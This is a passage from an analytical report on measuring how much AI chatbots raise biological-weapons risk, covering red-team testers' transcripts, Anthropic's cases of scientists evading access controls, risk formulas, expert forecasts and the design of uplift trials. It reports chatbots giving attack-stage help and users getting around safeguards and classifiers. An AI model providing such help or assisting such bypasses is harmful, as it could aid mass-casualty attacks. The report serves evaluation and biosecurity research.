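Specialists also disagree about who benefits from AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's main threat was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. But most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors.

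Part of the dispute is about definitions. Models seem able to supply know-how that experts haven't written down but could explain if asked. There is much less reason to think that a chatbot's answers can teach manual skills or replace an experienced team.

A novice can judge the advice more easily when mistakes show up soon. A beginner whose yeast starts growing again has good reason to think the advice worked, even if they couldn't assess it beforehand. When a fault appears only weeks later, after many other steps, the beginner can't easily tell which advice caused it. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in a model's answers to a harmless task and recording how many novices catch, and how late.

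### The testers' accounts of April 2026

In April 2026, several experts described their tests of chatbots to the *New York Times*. AI companies had hired some of them to look for dangers before a product's release. The experts shared more than a dozen conversations, some with models that were already public, in which chatbots discussed several stages of an attack, from obtaining materials to using a weapon. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one chatbot, which a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming, had answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. Another scientist received 8,000 words of instructions from a Google tool and judged them partly inaccurate but still a significant help to someone with malicious intent.

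The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists. One called some of the chatbots' proposals "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus and compared the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. He was more concerned about experienced people using AI.

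The companies' replies, as The Star reports them, went beyond the claim that the information was public. Google said that the information in conversations with an earlier version of Gemini was public, and added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. OpenAI said one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford stressed the difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false, since an answer that appears on no website, for example, can still be worthless.

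The same argument arose over a criminal case in the Indian state of Gujarat, where police arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to make a toxin for an Islamic State plot. A lead investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, according to public reports, the doctor had looked for information that was already online. The case suggests that would-be attackers use chatbots, but nobody has shown whether the doctor made more progress than he would have with an ordinary search.

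The transcripts have other limits as evidence. The testers are experts, so their questions contained knowledge a novice would lack. They also chose which conversations to share, and readers can't tell how many others produced nothing useful. The newspaper withheld the most sensitive details, which was responsible but leaves outsiders unable to check the answers.

Researchers could test whether the information was effectively public by giving the testers' questions to people with only an ordinary search engine and a time limit. Experts could then grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbots. If the searchers did equally well in a similar time, the companies would be right that the chatbots added little. If the searchers missed important parts or needed weeks, the companies would be right that the facts were public, but that would not answer the concern.

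Testing whether the answers help someone act would require uplift trials in a laboratory. Participants would need to write their own questions, because some of what the April testers got from the chatbots depended on knowing what to ask.

### The five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

The April accounts came from people testing the models. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for real projects that could support the development of biological weapons. The company says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no other private company had published such evidence.

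The users were working scientists. Three of the cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. Some of the work belonged to state-supported research programmes, and one project was planned for a military institute. All the users were in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and had got around its controls to reach Claude. They used it to plan studies, analyse data, design molecules on a computer and write grant applications and progress reports.

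Anthropic could not establish the research's ultimate purpose, and it said of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The virus research, like the H5N1 studies, was dual-use, and work on toxins can lead to painkillers or weapons. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. A secret weapons programme would want this, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to be discreet about unpublished work.

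Even researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An AI company that sees only part of a project in a chat will often know less about its purpose than the researchers do.

The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's classifiers kept the work on its weakest models. The company estimated that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. In another case, someone used Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but the people on these projects were specialists studying new compounds.

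None of these cases measures uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. They had training, colleagues and in some cases laboratories, so their baseline was high. An hour spent on a grant application may have replaced weeks of writing, but the experiments wouldn't necessarily happen sooner or work better. Anthropic judged from reading the conversations that the uplift was limited, and outsiders can't check that judgement because the company withheld the details.

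Banning an account doesn't show how much help the ban prevented, because a ban prevents very little if the user gets similar help elsewhere. One operator whom Anthropic banned in May was back within days, and their service sent sensitive requests to other companies' models.

The number of bans is also a poor guide to the amount of misuse. If 1,000 people misuse a model and the company catches 2% of them, it bans 20. If it starts catching 5%, it bans 50, even though the amount of misuse hasn't changed. Anthropic chose its five cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

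Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state-linked groups doing dual-use research routinely get around its controls, not as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. The effort these scientists made suggests they found the model useful, but they could have valued it as much for editing their papers as for its knowledge of biology.

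## How the added risk is calculated

Transcripts and case reports can show that someone got help from a model, but not how much more likely or more harmful an attack has become. To estimate that, analysts compare two versions of the world that differ only in whether people have AI models:

marginal risk = risk with AI − risk without AI

They can then break each of the two risks into four terms:

risk = number of actors × chance that each one attempts an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

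In an invented example, 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, which averages one attempt a year. If 1% of attempts succeed and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the risk is 10 expected deaths a year, although most years would have no deaths. If AI raises the chance of success to 1.5%, the risk rises to 15 expected deaths a year, so the marginal risk is 5 expected deaths a year.

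AI could change more than one term. If it also doubled the number of people who try, the risk would reach 30 and the marginal risk would be 20. Doubling the attempts alone would add 10, so the two changes together add more than the sum of their separate effects. An uplift trial mostly gives evidence about the chance of success. Estimates of the other terms have to come from historical cases, intelligence work or expert judgement.

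The probability and consequences of an attack can also affect each other. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, compares both for each attack scenario with and without the attacker's use of AI. AI raises the risk if one increases and the other doesn't fall enough to offset it. Walsh points out that a more dangerous pathogen could be harder to obtain and could provoke a stronger public-health response, so an increase in one may be partly offset by a decrease in the other.

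More people may attempt an attack if it looks feasible. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If so, a trial that measures only whether attempts succeed will miss any effect AI has on how many people try. Trained biologists have carried out few attacks, which is some evidence against this view, but people who finish a doctorate may be less inclined to violence than others who would like the same skills.

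### The six steps of the 2024 framework

Analysts also need to agree on which two worlds they are comparing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote them for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but analysts can apply them to other models too:

1. Identify the threat. Analysts specify the kind of misuse, who might attempt it and what resources they have. A lone novice and a state laboratory would need separate assessments.
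2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse would happen without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences. For biological weapons these include criminal law, screening of DNA orders and disease surveillance.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences. The baseline can be the world as it is, or a hypothetical one in which the developer releases the same model with more restrictions.
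5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Defenders can adapt, sometimes by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study identified a threat but neither established the existing risk nor gave evidence of marginal risk. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it isn't enough on its own to show that open models have increased the danger.

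They also think the steps explain why people have argued past each other. In the dispute over whether the information was already public, for example, one side has described a threat, the other has described the existing risk, and neither has measured how much risk the model adds.

The framework does not always support the sceptics' view. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to two other kinds of misuse, and judged the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, since attackers already had tools and defenders could use the same models.

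The framework's developers acknowledge that it can't settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the benefits against the risk. It also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet. Its result is a structured argument, so anyone who wants a figure still has to estimate the terms of the formula.

### A chain of steps

An attack's chance of success is hard to estimate directly, because an attack takes several steps and a failure at any one can end it. Analysts often estimate the chance of success at each step instead. If the steps are independent, meaning success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step.

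*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a chain like this to compare a few powerful actors with many weak ones. In its model, power follows a power law, so a few actors have a great deal and most have very little. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for the weakest actors, climbing steeply in the middle and levelling off near certainty for the strongest.

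In a simpler version with made-up numbers, ten well-resourced groups each have a 90% chance of passing each step, 100,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance, and all of them try. With five steps, about six groups and one amateur succeed, while with three, about seven groups and 100 amateurs do.

Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. When an attack requires many steps, the attacker is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

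AI could have a similar effect without removing any steps. If it raised the amateurs' chance from 10% to 20% at each of the five steps, about 32 would succeed instead of one. It is less clear whether AI can remove a step altogether. Walsh judged in 2024 that AI tools were not yet mature enough to replace a step reliably, though AI agents have since taken over more of the computer work.

Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step limits actors the most. A model that helps a lot with easy steps may therefore add little to the overall risk.

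### Why a ratio alone cannot state a risk

If a project has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance becomes 7.8%, which is 2.5 times as high. Adding a sixth step that succeeds only 1% of the time, with or without AI, lowers the overall chance to 0.031% without AI and 0.078% with it.

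| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 | 4.7 percentage points |
| Five steps and a sixth at 1% | 0.031% | 0.078% | 2.5 | 0.047 percentage points |

AI makes success 2.5 times as likely in both rows, but the absolute gain is a hundredth as large in the second. In 10,000 attempts, AI would lead to about 465 more successes at the five-step project and about five more at the six-step one. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show how many more successes to expect.

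The added risk is the absolute gain in the chance of success multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm each success would cause. A gain of 0.047 percentage points would be trivial for burglary but alarming for an attack that could kill a million people, if enough people attempted it.

The sixth step also matters when evaluators choose what to test. Raising its chance of success from 1% to 2% would double the overall chance, while raising one of the 50% steps to 51% would increase the overall chance by only a fiftieth. A study that tested only the five easier steps could therefore miss the most important improvement, even if it measured those steps perfectly.

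These figures depend on the steps being independent, and they often aren't. Someone who is careful at one laboratory task is probably careful at the next. In the extreme case, half of all people would pass every step and the other half would pass none. Each step would still have a 50% success rate, but 50% of people would finish the five-step project instead of 3.1%. If AI moved a tenth of all people from the failing group to the passing group, the share who finish would rise from 50% to 60%, which is only 1.2 times as high.

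People can also try again after a failure. With three attempts at each of the five steps, the overall chance of success would be about 51% without AI and 72% with it. The ratio between them falls from 2.5 to 1.4, but the absolute gain grows from about 5 percentage points to more than 20. A calculation that allows only one attempt per step may therefore overstate the ratio and understate the gain.

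Walsh calculated expected deaths using data from an early OpenAI trial, in which experts had scored written answers out of ten for each of five stages of an attack. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as chances of success, multiplied them across the five stages and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. This gave 500 expected deaths for people with the internet alone and 1,700 for people who also had a chatbot.

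Yet the trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Multiplying the stages together explains much of the contrast, because an average rise of about 28% at each of five stages is enough to produce a 3.4-fold rise overall. Multiplication magnifies chance differences between the groups just as it magnifies real ones.

The marks are also a poor substitute for probabilities. A plan that scores five out of ten may leave out half of what matters, and could be almost certain to fail. Walsh called the scenarios theoretical and noted that developing a plan is different from carrying it out, so the calculation is better read as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of risk.

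### A model with real estimates

A fuller attempt to fill in the formula comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. It covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups that try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates six quantities:

- how many people there are with different levels of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
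- what share would still be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to start an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

Righetti then considers a future AI system that enables another 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people produce workable attack plans. With no new safeguards, the estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

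The number of people able to carry out the technical work rises about elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic rises roughly sevenfold. The increases differ mainly because Righetti assumes that people with less training are much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. If that assumption is wrong, the added risk could be considerably larger.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so the top of the range without AI is higher than the central estimate with it. This overlap doesn't mean that AI may make no difference, because many of the same uncertain quantities go into both estimates, and an error in one of those quantities would tend to move both estimates in the same direction. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and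 gave somewhat lower figures, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Specialists have long argued about whether calculations like this suit terrorism, because attacks are rare and there is little data to check the results against. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions from similar models. Writing the terms down lets readers see which one they disagree with.

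The estimate also depends on which attackers it covers. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-authored the chain model, have criticised the wider focus on lone attackers. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes them arguing that it leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". A total for AI's marginal risk would have to include those threats as well as lone attackers, with different numbers for every term.

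### The moving baseline

The result also depends on what the world without the model already contains, such as earlier models, which causes the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.10% a year before anyone has an LLM, and each of four releases raises it by 30% over the previous level. The chance rises to 0.13%, 0.17%, 0.22% and finally 0.29%. Each developer can truthfully report a 30% increase, even though the four releases together have raised the chance to 2.9 times its original level.

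The same percentage increase also adds more risk with each release, because it multiplies a risk that earlier models have already raised. The first release adds 0.03 percentage points and the fourth adds almost 0.07.

OpenAI's safety framework instead uses a fixed baseline without AI. Under this approach, the fourth developer would report that the chance of an attack with its model available was 186% above the original level. That figure describes AI's total effect, but it includes the contribution of three earlier models that the fourth developer may have had nothing to do with.

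A baseline that includes existing AI models is better suited to the narrower question of whether withholding the new model would prevent any harm. If people can already download an equally helpful model, withholding another one achieves little. This argument is weaker when the existing model runs on a company's own servers, because the company could still add safeguards or withdraw it. Assuming that the existing model will always be as available as it is now makes the new model look safer than it might turn out to be.

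Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the years before LLMs, can overstate AI's contribution, because equipment gets cheaper and laboratory kits get easier to use whether or not anyone has AI. If better kits raised an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and AI then raised it to 3%, the total gain would be 2 percentage points, but AI would have contributed only one. To isolate AI's share, evaluators would need to compare the present world with the same world without AI. They can approximate this in a trial by giving two groups the same modern equipment and letting only one group use AI.

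Comparing a new model with both no AI and an existing model would show governments the total change in risk and developers what their next release adds. Making both comparisons takes more work because a trial would need at least three groups: people without AI, people with an existing model and people with the new one.

### The 2025 forecasts

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) for their judgement of the overall risk.

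The Forecasting Research Institute described its study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, at the time as the largest ever on expert views of how LLMs might enable bioweapon use. Of the experts who took part, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks.

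The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about failed experiments, and it rose by a similar amount for some other abilities. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

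The risk rises fivefold, an absolute increase of 1.2 percentage points. Because the question set a minimum of 100,000 deaths, that increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

The institute also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if two kinds of measures were in place:

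- Frontier models had to keep their weights private and have protections against users who try to get around their safeguards.
- Major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

In the experts' judgement, these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The conditional forecast doesn't quite show that the risk had therefore risen to 1.5%, because experts who imagine a model passing a difficult test may also imagine it having many other abilities, which a real model that passes could lack. Most participants had also misjudged how soon AI would pass the test, which gives some reason to doubt their other estimates.

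A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, points to a lower figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 experts and superforecasters after o3 had matched the virologists. The median forecast for a similar question about 2028 was still 0.3%, although the panel was different and the definition also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that LLMs had helped novices in a laboratory trial much less than the forecasters had expected.

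The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to only 0.7%. That result would follow if novices accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original risk and their share rose fivefold to 0.5 points, while the remaining 0.2 points, from sources such as states and laboratory accidents, stayed the same. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but the example shows why the total risk doesn't necessarily rise by the same ratio as novices' success rate in a trial.

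The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, perhaps because the evidence persuaded them or because they adjusted towards the group.

The gap was even larger in an earlier tournament, for a more extreme outcome. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%.

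A decade without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence about which estimate is better, so waiting will not settle these disagreements quickly. The chance of such a decade is about 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and still about 86% if it is 1.5%.

"Human-caused" covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so these forecasts are not estimates of bioweapon risk alone. An LLM might make accidents more likely by encouraging inexperienced people to attempt difficult work, or less likely by warning them about mistakes.

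### Acting before uplift is shown

Since the estimates are so uncertain, some people argue that developers and governments should act before anyone has demonstrated uplift. They base this on how unevenly harm is distributed across attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* models attack sizes with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most attacks kill few people and a very small number account for much of the expected harm. Under this model, a long record of minor attacks is weak evidence that the next one will be minor.

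For example, suppose 99 out of every 100 attacks kill 10 people and the other one kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack. But someone who had seen 50 attacks would more likely than not have seen only small ones, and might conclude that the average was 10.

When the possible harm is this large, even a small chance of real uplift can justify a precaution. Righetti values the added harm in the main scenario at about $100 billion a year. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that a model had reached that level would expect $5 billion of harm a year. By that reasoning, an effective safeguard that cost less than that would be worth having before a trial confirmed the danger. A clear result may also come only after the model has been in use for months.

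One objection to precaution is that it also does harm, much of it to legitimate researchers. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, ten of them malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine malicious questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Some of those legitimate questions might come from people working on vaccines or disease surveillance, so the filter could weaken defences against the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. The filter's value depends on how much answers to the nine malicious questions would have helped the people who asked them, and nobody has yet measured that uplift.

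Walsh argues that decision-makers should weigh any increase in risk against the technology's benefits, but adds that the benefits are about as hard to quantify. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) attempts this comparison for science as a whole. Among the forecasts it uses, those from superforecasters imply a 0.04% annual risk before 2030 of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population, while those from only 14 experts imply 0.18%. A restriction could easily seem worthwhile under the experts' estimate but not under the superforecasters'.

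If a small, unproven chance of disaster were enough on its own to justify restricting AI models, it would also justify restricting textbooks and journals. People who favour early action therefore still need at least a rough estimate of what a particular restriction would prevent.

How easily a decision can be reversed also matters. If a company filters a chatbot too heavily and a trial then finds little uplift, it can loosen the filter, though it will have lost some useful research in the meantime. But it can't recall a model's published weights if a trial finds substantial uplift. Weak evidence of uplift is therefore a stronger reason to withhold weights than to filter a chatbot, whose controls the company can change as results come in.

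## How an uplift trial is designed

An uplift trial provides evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one part of the risk calculation. Researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use an AI model, and compare how well they do. They first have to make three choices, each of which can raise or lower the result: what kind of attacker the participants represent, what harmless task replaces the dangerous one, and what the comparison group may use.

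Two studies from February 2026 differed in these choices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that Joe Torres worked on, in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices tried to solve biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

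### Choosing the actor

Most trials study novices working alone, who are easy to recruit and whom many experts worry about. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that evaluators should report uplift separately for different kinds of user. Trials with novices can't measure the uplift to a state programme, which may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable. But because it has staff and equipment, even a modest improvement could matter more than a large one for an amateur.

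The novices in these trials also vary widely in background. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, but half of the participants came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues gave written questions to ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, and coding tasks to 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program.

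Universities are the easiest place to find volunteers, and 81% of the participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most such studies will probably use college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. The students' results apply to a would-be attacker only if AI helps students and attackers about equally.

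Researchers could also study teams, which resemble groups like Aum Shinrikyo more closely than individuals do. But 150 people in teams of five produce only 30 results, so a trial of teams would need many more participants to be as informative as a trial of individuals.

### Choosing a harmless task

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use a proxy task, a harmless one that needs similar skills. A written plan can cover every stage of an attack, but experts have to judge whether it would work. Questions with known answers are easier to mark but test only knowledge. Laboratory work also tests practical skill but costs much more.

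Hong and colleagues gave participants five laboratory tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. The materials were harmless, and the tasks were biologically unrelated so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

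Even so, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up. They did each task separately, so they never had to make the product of one step work in the next, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. An attacker would have to do all of this without attracting attention. The trial understates uplift if AI helps with the missing steps, but if those steps stop nearly everyone with or without AI, success in the trial would seldom lead to an attack.

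*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that laboratory trials may overestimate uplift if the task is too easy or the researchers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They may underestimate it if participants have much less time than an attacker would.

A task can also provide help that participants would otherwise have gotten from AI. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the scientific paper on which their longest problem was based. Both groups still had to interpret the paper, but neither had to find it, which probably narrowed the possible gap between them.

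### Choosing the baseline and the model

Researchers who compare AI users with people who have no sources will exaggerate uplift, since almost any reference would help. The internet without AI is a fairer baseline. A third option is to use an existing model as the baseline. The AI developer Reflection did this in a small trial for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which novices wrote plans with help from either Beam or an earlier model, Kimi K3.

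That comparison is suited to testing whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already get. But Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, which a comparison between two models can't establish. The two groups could have scored the same even if both models had helped a great deal. Low marks might show that the plans were poor, but not how much worse they would have been with only a search engine.

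Researchers also have to decide whether to test one model or several. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping to one version throughout, so that it is clear what was tested. Hong and colleagues instead offered all the leading models from three companies and added new ones as they came out, including two in the trial's last few weeks. Zhang and colleagues also offered several models and added Claude Opus 4 halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it. Offering several models is closer to how people use AI, because participants can switch models and check one against another, but it makes it harder to tell which model produced the effect.

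### Keeping AI out of the comparison group

Because search engines now show AI-written answers, researchers have to remove AI from the internet before they can use it as a baseline.

Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and phones for the study and blocked AI on the devices and the network. The blocks covered chatbot websites and the AI overviews in search results. The comparison group could still use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. They could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging, so nobody could ask an expert for help.

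Outside the sessions, the researchers had to rely on a rule against using AI for the tasks. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group reported occasional AI use. Leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions, but others may have broken the rule without admitting it.

Zhang and colleagues relied more on instructions. They told the comparison group to use Google's "Web" tab, which lists links without the AI overview, and they logged all use of the models on the study's own platform. They acknowledge that someone could have opened a chatbot elsewhere, but they thought this unlikely because most of the people answering written questions were hourly staff who worked in person and had little to gain from cheating.

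If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, the measured uplift will be too low. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 18%, an uplift of 13 percentage points. If a tenth of the comparison group secretly use it and benefit fully, that group's success rate rises to 6.3% and the measured uplift falls to 11.7 points. If half of them use it, the measured uplift falls by half, to 6.5 points.

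Strict blocking can instead inflate the measured uplift. If neither group can ask questions on a forum, the effect attributed to the model may include help that a stranger on the forum would have given.

### What an internet without AI represents

For many people, the control group's internet without AI is now an artificial restriction. Someone who usually asks a chatbot may be worse at searching than a similar person was in 2020, which would inflate the measured uplift. On the other hand, blocking chatbots doesn't remove AI-written pages from search results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews in which 16 people who had run uplift trials described such problems, including shifting baselines and large differences in how well participants use AI.

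Despite these problems, the restricted internet is still the best available stand-in for a world without AI.

### Safeguards, training and effort

Evaluators also have to decide how hard to try to get the model's best performance (elicitation), including whether to leave its safeguards on.

The models in the laboratory trial ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. A trial without classifiers estimates what a user could get if the safeguards failed, or if the user had a copy of the model without them. Removing the classifiers also prevents them from blocking harmless coursework and making the model look incapable. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on their longest problem, so a low score could mean that the model refused to answer, not that it didn't know the answer.

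A trial with the safeguards on better reflects what most people would get from the public product. But McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, that if a company reports only those results, its model will seem less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses the safeguards. They ask companies to state which safeguards were active. Testing the same model with and without the safeguards would show how much protection they provide.

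Participants also need to know how to use the model. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course on LLMs that included writing prompts, uploading images and dealing with made-up answers. They gave it before assigning people to groups so that the training could not differ between groups. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. The researchers caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because more skilled users might have got more out of the same models.

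Motivation is harder to imitate. Zhang and colleagues paid participants by the hour with no reward for good answers, which reduced the temptation to cheat but also gave them less reason to persist. Hong and colleagues added a bonus for completing the protocol. Neither form of payment reproduces the commitment of someone who has planned an attack for months. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because a determined person might keep questioning a model until its advice worked, or might eventually find the answer without one.

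### Assigning people at random

If volunteers could choose their group, the AI group might attract people who were already better with computers, and the researchers could mistake their ability for uplift. Random assignment prevents this by spreading such differences between the groups by chance, including differences nobody has thought to measure.

In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, so anyone could check that the groups weren't rigged. Zhang and colleagues assigned their coding participants at random, but had the ten people answering written questions alternate between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability, which is valuable in such a small group. But someone who learns a concept from a chatbot still knows it when they later work without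 one.

Participants inevitably know whether they have a chatbot. Those without one may feel unfairly treated and give up, which would exaggerate uplift, or they may work harder to prove they can manage without it, which would hide some of the uplift.

### Scoring without knowing the groups

The people who judge the results can work blind, without knowing who had AI. Participants in the laboratory trial went by names like "Wise Wolf". Two couriers who knew which participants had AI collected the samples but took no part in the assessment. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them.

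Blinding proved useful when the researchers decided after the trial that the pass mark for one task was too high. They lowered it before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a mark to favour either one.

Written answers are harder to score blind, because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. In Zhang and colleagues' study, responses from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency and length without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Marking plans against a list of required elements reduces this problem, and Reflection used a list of 14. Answers that are simply right or wrong mostly avoid it.

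Researchers also need to decide in advance which result matters most. If AI makes no difference and they test five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

An all-or-nothing outcome like this is clear but discards information, because someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never started. The researchers therefore also recorded how far each person got. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes separate measures of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

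If struggling participants quit more often in one group than in the other, comparing only those who stayed will make that group look better than it was. In the laboratory trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not having finished.

### What a trial can detect

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, and four succeed without AI and eight with it. The success rate has doubled, from 5.3% to 10.7%, but four extra successes could easily be luck.

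A confidence interval shows how uncertain a trial's result is because of chance. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about 3 percentage points worse with AI to 14 points better. The interval includes zero, so the researchers would report no statistically significant difference, but the data are also compatible with a large benefit.

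Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Suppose another trial has 75 people per group and a true success rate of 5% without AI. The researchers use a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for improvement and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if AI makes no difference. How high would the true success rate with AI have to be for the trial to have 80% power?

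The answer is about 18%, using the normal approximation, which treats chance variation as a bell curve:

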